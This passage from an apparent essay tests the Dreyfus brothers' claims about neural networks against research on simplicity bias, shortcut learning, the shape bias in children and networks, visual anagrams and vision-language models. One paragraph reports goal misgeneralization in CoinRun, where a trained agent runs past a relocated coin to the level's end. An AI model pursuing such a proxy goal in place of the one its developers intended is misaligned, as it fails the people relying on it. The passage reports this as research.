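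*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) reports the most extreme results. Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. Researchers had usually welcomed it as a reason networks generalize well, but had left "simple" vague. Shah and colleagues define a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in a boundary between the classes. One piece is enough if all positive examples have high values of the cue and all negative ones have low values, while five bands of values with alternating labels require four pieces.

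One of their datasets had one simple (one-cut) cue and 249 complex (four-cut) cues, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To see which cues a trained network used, they shuffled a cue's values between examples. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the network's ranking of the examples to chance, while shuffling all 249 complex cues had no effect on it. When they removed the simple cue and trained again, networks learned the complex cues and reached 100% accuracy, so the original networks had not used cues that they could have learned.

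The same thing happened with pictures that showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, where a zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

All of these cues predicted the labels perfectly, so the networks made no mistakes in training. Shah and colleagues therefore made the simple cue noisy, so that it allowed only 95% accuracy, and kept several more complex cues that were still perfect. The networks still used only the noisy cue. They scored 98% or more on their training examples and about 94% to 95% on new ones, which suggests that they memorized many of the exceptions. The networks kept the simple rule even though some training examples contradicted it, which is the kind of evidence that the Dreyfus argument lacked.

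But these datasets are highly artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the lesson applies more widely. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that such work used partly synthetic data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. It proposes a rigorous account for networks with one hidden layer. Hermann and Lampinen's picture experiments were less extreme. When one cue was perfectly reliable and another only partly reliable, training always strengthened the network's representation of the perfectly reliable one.

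People can prefer simple cues too. Someone sorting the stacked pictures might well read the digit and ignore the car, and the Dreyfus brothers themselves explained people's agreement on 8 after 2, 4, 6 by a shared sense of what is simple. But people and networks differ in what counts as simple. For Shah's networks, a cue was simpler if it needed fewer cuts through the input values, and a cow's outline could need a great many cuts while a green background needs few.

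### Where availability comes from

A defender of the data-fault view could object that the size of an object and the strength of a signal are properties of the data, since whoever made the pictures could have made the birds larger. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) partly supports this objection. (The NTK, or neural tangent kernel, describes how changing a network's output on one example affects its output on others.) The paper shows that linear networks trained on clusters of similar examples first learn the directions that point towards large clusters. If most waterbirds in a collection appear on water, those pictures form a large cluster, and the network learns to use the background early.

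The advantage can outlast training. In their simplest case the clusters lie at right angles to each other, and the final weight on a cluster's direction has the size

$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k m_k}{s+\pi_k m_k^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $m_k$ is its distance from the origin and $s$ is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters at distance 1, one with 45% of the data and the other with 5%. If $s$ is 1, the weights are about 0.31 and 0.05, a ratio of more than six to one. If $s$ is 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83. So an imbalance in the data does lasting harm mainly when the examples within each cluster vary a lot, as real photographs do. Lim and colleagues also found this pattern in a small nonlinear network.

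*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a network's preference for simplicity can do harm even when all groups are equally common and there is no obvious shortcut, because some groups are more complex for the network than others.

The training procedure matters too. Li and colleagues, who study shortcuts using game theory, trained networks on coloured handwritten digits. The networks learned to use colour very quickly and came to rely mainly on the digit itself only later. Adding random noise to the pictures strengthened the reliance on colour, although the noise was unrelated to the label. Using smaller batches (the groups of examples from which the optimizer works out each update) weakened it. Their mathematical explanation assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two cues, which may not hold in general. The batch-size result still counts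 against the view that shortcuts are purely a fault of the data, because changing the batch size doesn't change the examples.

### People and networks with the same pictures

None of these experiments shows what people would do with the same choice. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) trained people and convolutional networks to sort the same unfamiliar objects into five categories, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Each object consisted of coloured patches grouped into segments. The overall shape indicated the category, and so did one other cue, which differed between experiments: a patch of a certain colour in a certain place, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure.

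After training, the researchers tested each learner on four kinds of new pictures to see what it had learned. The first kind had both cues, the second had only the shape, and the third had only the other cue. In the fourth, the shape came from one category and the other cue came from a different one. A learner that used shape would do well whenever the shape was present and fail when it was missing.

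In one version of each experiment, both cues always indicated the right answer. In another, only 80% of the training pictures contained the shape, while all of them contained the other cue. Twenty-five people took part in each version. In a later experiment, there was no useful shape, and separate groups of people had to learn each of the other cues by itself.

| Cue that competed with shape | People's choice when both cues were always right | People's choice when shape was right less often | People's accuracy without a useful shape |
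|---|---|---|---|
| Place and colour of one patch | Shape | Shape | 17.5% |
| Colour of one segment | Shape | Shape | 21.5% |
| Average size of the patches | Shape | Shape | 52.4% |
| Colour of the whole figure | 12 used shape, 13 colour | 7 used shape, 18 colour | 98.7% |

In the first three rows, people who had learned with both cues performed at chance when they saw only the cue that competed with shape. Even when shape was less reliable, they had not noticed the other cue, which was clearly visible and always predicted the correct answer.

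The main network was a ResNet-50 pretrained to classify ImageNet pictures. When shape and the competing cue both always indicated the right answer, the network favored the competing cue in all four experiments, although it usually learned something about shape as well. When shape became less reliable, it relied almost entirely on the competing cue. It learned all four competing cues easily when shape was not useful.

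Malhotra and colleagues compared people and networks with an ideal learner, a statistical program with no prior preferences that used all the evidence in the training pictures. The ideal learner learned both cues. People typically learned only one, and the networks also favoured one, though not the same one as people. In the patch experiment, the ideal learner followed the patch when the cues conflicted. The patch had an advantage there because the blank spots where other categories had their patches were also informative. In the other three experiments, the ideal learner was evenly divided, as expected if neither cue had an advantage.

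To test whether training on shape would change which cue the network used, Malhotra and colleagues repeated the experiments with a ResNet-50 already trained on the repainted pictures that had given networks a strong shape bias in 2018. It used shape more than before, but still switched to the other cue when that cue became more predictive. It switched even when they froze all but the last of its 50 layers.

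People's preference was much harder to change, perhaps partly because of a limit on what they could learn. In a final experiment, the researchers told people which cue to look for, showed them two examples, gave them three seconds per picture instead of one, and offered a larger bonus. People still performed at chance with the patch and with the segment colour. Malhotra and colleagues suspect limits on working memory, since a person has to keep track of five colours and the category that goes with each. Each group had only ten people. Longer practice might also have helped, since there were only 300 training pictures and networks typically see every training picture many times.

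These results support the weak Dreyfus claim in the situation that matters most, where the human cue and another cue fit the examples equally well. They also fit the brothers' suggestion that people bring a sense of similarity to the task instead of learning it from the examples. But they don't show that this sense comes from brain-like construction. The adults in the study had spent their lives among objects that shape helps to identify, and in some studies, very young children developed a shape preference after being taught new categories intensively. On the real-cue view, the network arguably did better than the people, who missed the segment colour even though it was the better guide to the category.

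### Do copies of the same network agree?

The networks in these experiments mostly generalized in the same way, whereas Dreyfus and Dreyfus had warned that networks with the same training could give different answers on new cases. The model with two perfect cues shows how different starting weights could cause such differences. Suppose its weights start at −0.2 and 0.6 instead of zero. Its output on every training example is still zero at first, since $3\times(-0.2)+0.6=0$, and training still adds 0.3 and 0.1. The final weights are 0.1 and 0.7, as in the third row of the earlier table. With these weights, the model fits the training data perfectly but follows the weak cue when the cues conflict.

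In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT on MultiNLI. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifying layer and in the order of the training examples. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's own test pairs, but their accuracy on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

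The BERT in the original HANS experiment got every such pair wrong, and the retrained copies show that this was partly bad luck. We can't tell from one trained network how others trained the same way would behave. But luck doesn't explain all the errors, because even the best copy got a third of these pairs wrong, where guessing would get half wrong.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in networks they retrained for vision and medical tasks, so it is not limited to BERT. In both studies, the brothers' warning held for inputs for which the training data allowed different answers, but not for new examples of the same kind as the training data.

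If copies of a network learn different rules, a developer can discover the problem by comparing them, without knowing the right answers, and can keep the copy that does best on a well-chosen test. But if every copy prefers the same wrong cue, they will agree, and comparing them won't reveal the problem. Shah and colleagues averaged the predictions of several independently trained networks, and the combination still ignored every complex cue. They also found that a small change to the input designed to fool one kind of network also fooled very different kinds, presumably because all of them relied on the same simple cue.

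The evidence that networks share a preference is strongest where one cue is much easier to extract, as in Shah's datasets and Hermann and Lampinen's coloured shapes. Variation between runs is clearest in the retrained BERTs, where the training task left the treatment of word order largely open. Perhaps small chance differences decide the outcome only when the competing rules are about equally available. In the linear model with strengths of 3 and 1, the starting weights must favour the weak cue considerably to change the outcome. If the strengths were 1.05 and 1, less than a tenth of that imbalance would be enough. Consistent with this, Hermann and Lampinen found that networks trained on easy cues had more similar internal responses from one run to the next than networks trained on hard ones.

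Only the shared preference gives the middle Dreyfus claim much support, because a preference that persists across many designs is what one would expect if networks had their own standard of similarity. If copies of one design range from 0% to 66% on the same test, the design alone can't determine how they generalize, and some unbrainlike copies generalize considerably more like people than others do.

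### The coin at the end of the level

The same ambiguity arises when a network chooses actions instead of labels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent, a program that acts to earn a reward, on a platform game called CoinRun. The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin that was always at the far right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same reward in training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping competently over the obstacles. Its skills had carried over to the new levels, but it had not learned the intended goal. A person playing without instructions would face the same ambiguity, but would probably go for the coin because many other games involve collecting coins.

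## Can a network acquire human cue preferences without a human body?

Malhotra and colleagues taught adults to sort unfamiliar objects, and the adults usually went by shape, even when another visible cue was more reliable. The strong Dreyfus claim is that people get preferences like this from having a human body and a human culture, so a network with neither won't share them. The preference for shape is a good test of this claim because psychologists have watched it develop in children and engineers have repeatedly tried to produce it in networks.

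### How children come to prefer shape

In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed preschool children a roughly U-shaped wooden object and told them it was "a dax". They then showed the children objects that differed from it in shape, size or material, and asked which were also daxes. The children extended the name to objects of the same shape, even when the material was very different. Psychologists call this tendency the shape bias, and the score for cue-conflict images is named after it.

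In *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues review thirty years of such experiments. They concede that the original study had too few children and too little statistical power by today's standards, but conclude from later work that the effect, which appears at around age two, is robust.

Children could be born with a preference that matures by that age, or they could learn it. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, tried to teach it early. They recruited sixteen 17-month-olds, who were too young to extend names by shape, and gave eight of them seven weekly play sessions with four made-up names, such as "wif" and "zup". Each name belonged to two objects that shared only their shape. During each game the experimenter also brought out an object of a different shape and told the child it was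 not a wif.

The test used new objects and new names. The child saw one object, heard its name, and chose among three others, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. A child who guessed would pick the shape match 33% of the time. The trained children picked it 70% of the time and the untrained ones 34%. Parents reported that the trained children also learned about 41 object names outside the laboratory during the study, and the untrained children about 14.

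A second experiment, with 24 other children, separated the effect of the names from the effect of the shapes.

| What the eight children in each group played with | Choices by the trained property, for familiar objects | Choices by shape, for new objects with new names |
|---|---|---|
| Named objects, alike in shape | 66% | 65% |
| The same objects without names | 62% | 32% |
| Named objects, alike in colour or texture | 67% | 34% |

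The children who heard no names also noticed the shapes of the objects they played with. But only those who heard names for objects alike in shape went on to use shape for objects they had never seen. The groups had only eight children each, although the top row repeats the result of the first experiment. These results are strong evidence that children can learn to prefer shape, but they don't show that children learn to see shape in the first place. Smith and colleagues leave open whether naming creates a child's sense of shape or builds on an existing one.

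Kucker and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the teaching experiments, give further evidence that the shape bias is learned. A child's vocabulary predicts the bias better than age does. Children who know more names for solids grouped by material, such as chalk and ice, are less likely to extend new names by shape. The language a child speaks also matters. In one experiment, children saw objects with four short pipe cleaners attached, which could look like limbs. English-speaking children extended an object's name to others of the same shape, while Japanese-speaking children, whose language has different verbs for animate and inanimate things, extended it only to objects that matched in both shape and texture.

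So the human preference varies slightly from place to place, which supports the cultural half of the strong claim. But these children seem to learn how words relate to things, and a network could learn that too.

The evidence about the body is weaker. Before children use overall shape, they recognize many things by a distinctive part, such as a duck's bill, a cat's whiskers or the wheels of a car. BagNets also relied on such parts, recognizing flamingos by their beaks, but did not go on to use overall shape. Kucker and colleagues suggest that handling things helps children past this stage, because turning an object over produces a series of views that reveal its three-dimensional shape. Infants' hand-eye coordination in play predicts their later word learning, but this doesn't show that handling is necessary. Kucker and colleagues say only that it may play a crucial role.

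Young children sometimes name objects by shape rather than by use, even though they have hands to use them with. *Objects' Shape, Not Function, Found to Be Key in Early Language Development* (Maugh, 1998) describes an experiment by Landau's team in which children were more likely to use the word "comb" for a comb-shaped piece of paper than for a toy rake or a plastic fork, although the rake and the fork would have worked as combs. Later experiments found that preschoolers do go by function when it explains why an object is built as it is.

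### A child's test for networks

*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) describes two early attempts to find the same preference in networks. In 2017, Ritter and colleagues showed that convolutional networks trained on photographs grouped unfamiliar objects by shape rather than colour. Feinman and Lake simulated the teaching experiment in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018). They made artificial objects, each with a shape, a colour and a texture, and trained small networks on categories organized by shape. The networks learned a shape bias from very few examples.

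A network with no body can therefore learn a preference for shape from the same kind of training as children. But in both cases, the training was designed so that shape was the only reliable cue. Ritter's networks learned to prefer shape over colour without such a design, but colour may have been a weak competing cue.

Tartaglini and colleagues therefore set shape against texture, in a test closer to the one for children. They showed a network three pictures: an object, a second with the same shape, and a third with the same texture. A network can't point, so they recorded its internal responses to each picture as a list of numbers and compared the lists by their cosine similarity,

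$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when two lists are proportional and lower when their patterns differ. Suppose the object produces the responses (3, 1), the shape match (2, 2) and the texture match (1, 3). The similarity is 0.89 for the shape match and 0.60 for the texture match, so this counts as a choice of shape.

With the original cue-conflict images, most networks chose texture even more often than in 2018, and the ordinary ResNet-50 chose shape only 2% of the time. As Tartaglini and colleagues faded the background texture to white, every network chose shape more often. On plain white, the ordinary ResNet-50 chose shape slightly more often than texture. Vision transformers, a newer design that cuts a picture into patches and can combine information from distant patches, chose shape 70% to 80% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained without labels, using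 a method called DINO, chose shape nearly 100% of the time.

These figures call for some caution, because a ResNet-50 with random weights also preferred shape. The shape match had the same outline in the same place as the first object, so many of their pixels agreed. Tartaglini and colleagues then moved the objects around, and the networks still chose shape more often than chance. Finally, they tested the networks on made-up shapes and textures, as child psychologists do. The networks chose shape less often than before, and some preferred texture when the objects were large. When these unfamiliar objects also varied in position, untrained copies of ResNet-50 chose at random, while the trained network chose shape more often than they did. Its training on photographs had evidently taught it something about shape that carried over to new objects.

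The networks' test still differs from the children's because nobody told the networks a name. In the 2002 experiment, children extended their shape preference to new things only if they had heard names. Comparing a network's internal responses is closer to asking a child which things look alike than to asking which one is also called a "dax".

### Seeing through a child's camera

One network in the comparison learned without labels from video recorded by a head-mounted camera, which one child wore at regular intervals between the ages of 6 and 32 months. English-speaking children usually acquire the shape bias during this period. On white backgrounds, this network also chose shape 70% to 80% of the time, but it did so less often with the made-up objects.

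The child's movements, including handling objects, determined what the camera recorded, and the network had no control over it. If Kucker and colleagues are right that handling produces especially useful views of an object, the network could have benefited from those views without handling anything itself. The result is therefore compatible with the idea that a body matters, provided that it can be someone else's body.

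Such video doesn't seem necessary either, since the vision transformers did about as well on the same test after training on ordinary pictures. The head-camera network also received no names, which suggests that a network can acquire some preference for shape in a different way from the children in the teaching experiment. Tartaglini and colleagues say they find this puzzling.

### Much more data than a child gets

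By 2022, networks trained on very large image collections could recognize noisy and distorted pictures about as well as people. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) asked whether people also have this ability because they have seen so many things. If so, young children should be much worse at it than adults. The researchers tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 with a computer game that showed each picture for 0.3 seconds, after which the child pointed to one of 16 icons.

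Children aged 4 to 6 coped with the distortions better than networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures. Most of the networks that matched people had trained on 14 million to 3.6 billion pictures. Huber and colleagues estimated how many "images" a child has seen and concluded that children need relatively little data. In cue-conflict images the children relied heavily on shape, as adults did, though the icons may have biased them towards it, as critics said of the 2018 experiment. The networks did not rely heavily on shape, even those that had matched human accuracy on distorted pictures.

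Training on captions seems to bring networks closer to people. CLIP, which learned to match 400 million pictures with their captions, came closest to people when Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time. It was also among the networks most like human vision on a range of tests in a 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues. But a network can score similarly to people and still make different mistakes, as even robust networks did in earlier work that Burgert and colleagues cite.

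### The same pieces in a different order

A network's shape bias can rise just because it gets worse at using texture, so Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) measured the use of configural shape directly in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They made pairs of pictures in which both pictures use the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other.

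Doshi and colleagues made these pairs with an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written description. At each step, they computed one correction for the current picture and another for the rearranged picture. They moved the second correction back to the original positions, combined it with the first, and applied the result, so the finished picture had to work in both arrangements.

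The collection has 72 pairs and nine kinds of animal. The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a network names both pictures correctly:

$$\text{CSS}=\frac{\text{pairs with both pictures named correctly}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Random guessing would correctly name about one picture in nine, and both pictures in about one pair in 81, or 1.2%. A classifier that responded only to which pieces were present would score zero, because it would give both pictures in a pair the same name.

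| Network | What it learned from | Correct first guesses on ImageNet | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Labelled photographs | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Labelled pictures | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2, a vision transformer | Pictures without labels or captions | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP, a vision transformer | Pictures with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |

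Rearranging the pieces creates new patterns where their edges meet, and a network might have recognized the animals from those patterns. The BagNet's score helps to rule this out, because a BagNet is well suited to using such patterns but scored barely above chance.

SigLIP and ViT-B/16 have the same basic design and nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, but SigLIP named both pictures correctly in more than three times as many pairs. The best of the 86 networks came close to the score of people who saw each picture for three-quarters of a second. Doshi and colleagues also tested networks modelled on the brain's visual system, but the top scorers were all transformers trained on captions or without labels. This is further evidence against the middle Dreyfus claim.

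Training on Stylized-ImageNet greatly raised the shape bias but had little or no effect on the configural score. Training on pictures altered to fool the network had the same effects. Masking the background texture in the test pictures raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as stylized training did. A network can therefore reach a human-like shape bias without using the arrangement of parts as people do. Across all the networks, shape bias and configural score had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

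Doshi and colleagues also looked at how DINOv2 combines the pieces of an anagram. The network divides a picture into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, so each piece is roughly four patches wide. The score fell sharply when they stopped patches in one of the middle layers from using information more than one or two patches away, but it barely changed when they blocked the nearby information instead. This is good evidence that the network combines distant parts of the picture.

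The gap between 23.6% and 77.8% is probably less dramatic than it looks, because a network scores only if it names both pictures correctly. If its success on one picture were independent of its success on the other, these figures would correspond to naming about 49% and 88% of single pictures. The anagrams also look like simple paintings in black on grey, and the captioned pictures used to train some networks may include more art than the labelled photographs used to train others. That can't fully explain the gap, though, because the networks trained only on the painted surfaces of Stylized-ImageNet did hardly any better than ordinary ones.

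### Shapes that have no name

The networks had learned names for all the animals in the anagrams, but Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested models that accept both pictures and text on shapes that mostly have no name. A program cut these shapes out of photographs by finding patches that differed from their surroundings in colour or brightness. The model saw one shape and had to pick the same shape from three options. The researchers might have rotated the matching shape, filled it with a different texture or changed its background. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

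The models matched 91% to 100% of plain white shapes on black when the shapes were not rotated. With rotation and new textures on both the shape and the background, the best model fell to 79%, and several fell below 65%. People matched essentially all of them. The models did better when the shape was the outline of a familiar object, such as a car or a cat, and the best reached 91% under the same changes. When asked to explain their answers, the models usually described a shape as, for example, "bulky", or compared it to a bird or a house. Their descriptions of the same shape often changed when it was rotated or given a new texture.

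Eppel and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models that newer ones have since replaced, so the exact scores are out of date. The contrast between named and nameless shapes is more informative, because it suggests that these models' human-like performance with familiar objects depended partly on having words for them. Something similar may be true of some children. Kucker and colleagues report that children who are late to talk often fail to recognize simplified models of familiar things, which other children their age recognize easily.

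Eppel and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on the matching task, and the networks made almost no mistakes. A network evidently needs neither a body nor a culture to match shapes as people do, once somebody has decided that it should match by shape. The strong Dreyfus claim is that making that decision requires a body and a culture.

### Are captions a form of upbringing?

Networks without bodies now come close to people on several tests of shape, which is evidence against the strong claim. Its defenders can reply that these networks learned from us. People write "cat" under pictures of tabbies, bronze statues and pencil drawings, which have similar outlines and very different surfaces. A network that has to match such pictures to their captions will do better if it uses shape. Smith and colleagues taught the toddlers in much the same way, using one name for two objects that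 shared only a shape. On this account, captions pass on what people consider alike, and so provide some of the socialization described as necessary in the 1992 paper.

This account is reasonable for CLIP and SigLIP but fits DINOv2 less well, because DINOv2 learned without captions and still scored 61.1% on the anagrams. People influenced DINOv2 too, though in a way very different from growing up in a society. They took the photographs, chose the training method and supplied the labels for the simple classifier that turns its responses into names. Tartaglini and colleagues suspect that the original DINO network's strong shape preference came from blurring and colour changes that its developers applied to the training pictures.

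The Dreyfus brothers' own paper also makes it hard to count captions as socialization. Discussing everyday skills such as holding a conversation or hammering a nail, they write that involvement in real situations seems "crucial", and that people who have only a verbal description of such a situation do not reliably predict what they would do in it. A caption is a verbal description, and a network trained on millions of captions has never been involved in a real situation. If socialization requires involvement, CLIP and SigLIP have not had it, and their results count against the claim that socialization is necessary for this preference.

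Defenders of the strong claim could loosen its demand for a culture, so that learning from things people have written and photographed is enough. The results would then fit the claim, but it would be much weaker. It would require only that a network get its sense of similarity from human examples, and many people who blame shortcuts on bad data would agree with that. Similarly, if the effects of having a human body can reach a network through a child's head camera, or through the way people frame a photograph, the network doesn't need a body of its own.

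In their 1988 essay, the brothers argued that a network needs a body only if it learns from its own experience, so this evidence counts less against that essay. DINOv2 is not a counterexample, even though it learned without labels, because it never acted in the world or had to judge whether an action was appropriate, and its developers had fixed in advance what counted as success. Neither naming animals nor matching outlines tests the ability that the 1988 essay was about.

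These tests also leave out the situation, which the brothers thought essential. Kucker and colleagues describe 16-month-olds who paid more attention to an object's material when they sat in a high chair than when they sat at an ordinary table. Most of what children encounter in a high chair is food, which is grouped by material. The children's idea of what counted as the same kind of thing changed with the situation, even though the object was the same. Tests of shape bias in networks usually show an object against a blank or meaningless background and count only one answer as right. A better test of the strong claim would put the same object in situations where people would group it differently, and check whether the network's grouping changed in the same way. One way to set up those situations is through language, since Gavrikov and colleagues (2025) have already studied whether a written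 prompt can steer a vision-language model between shape and texture.
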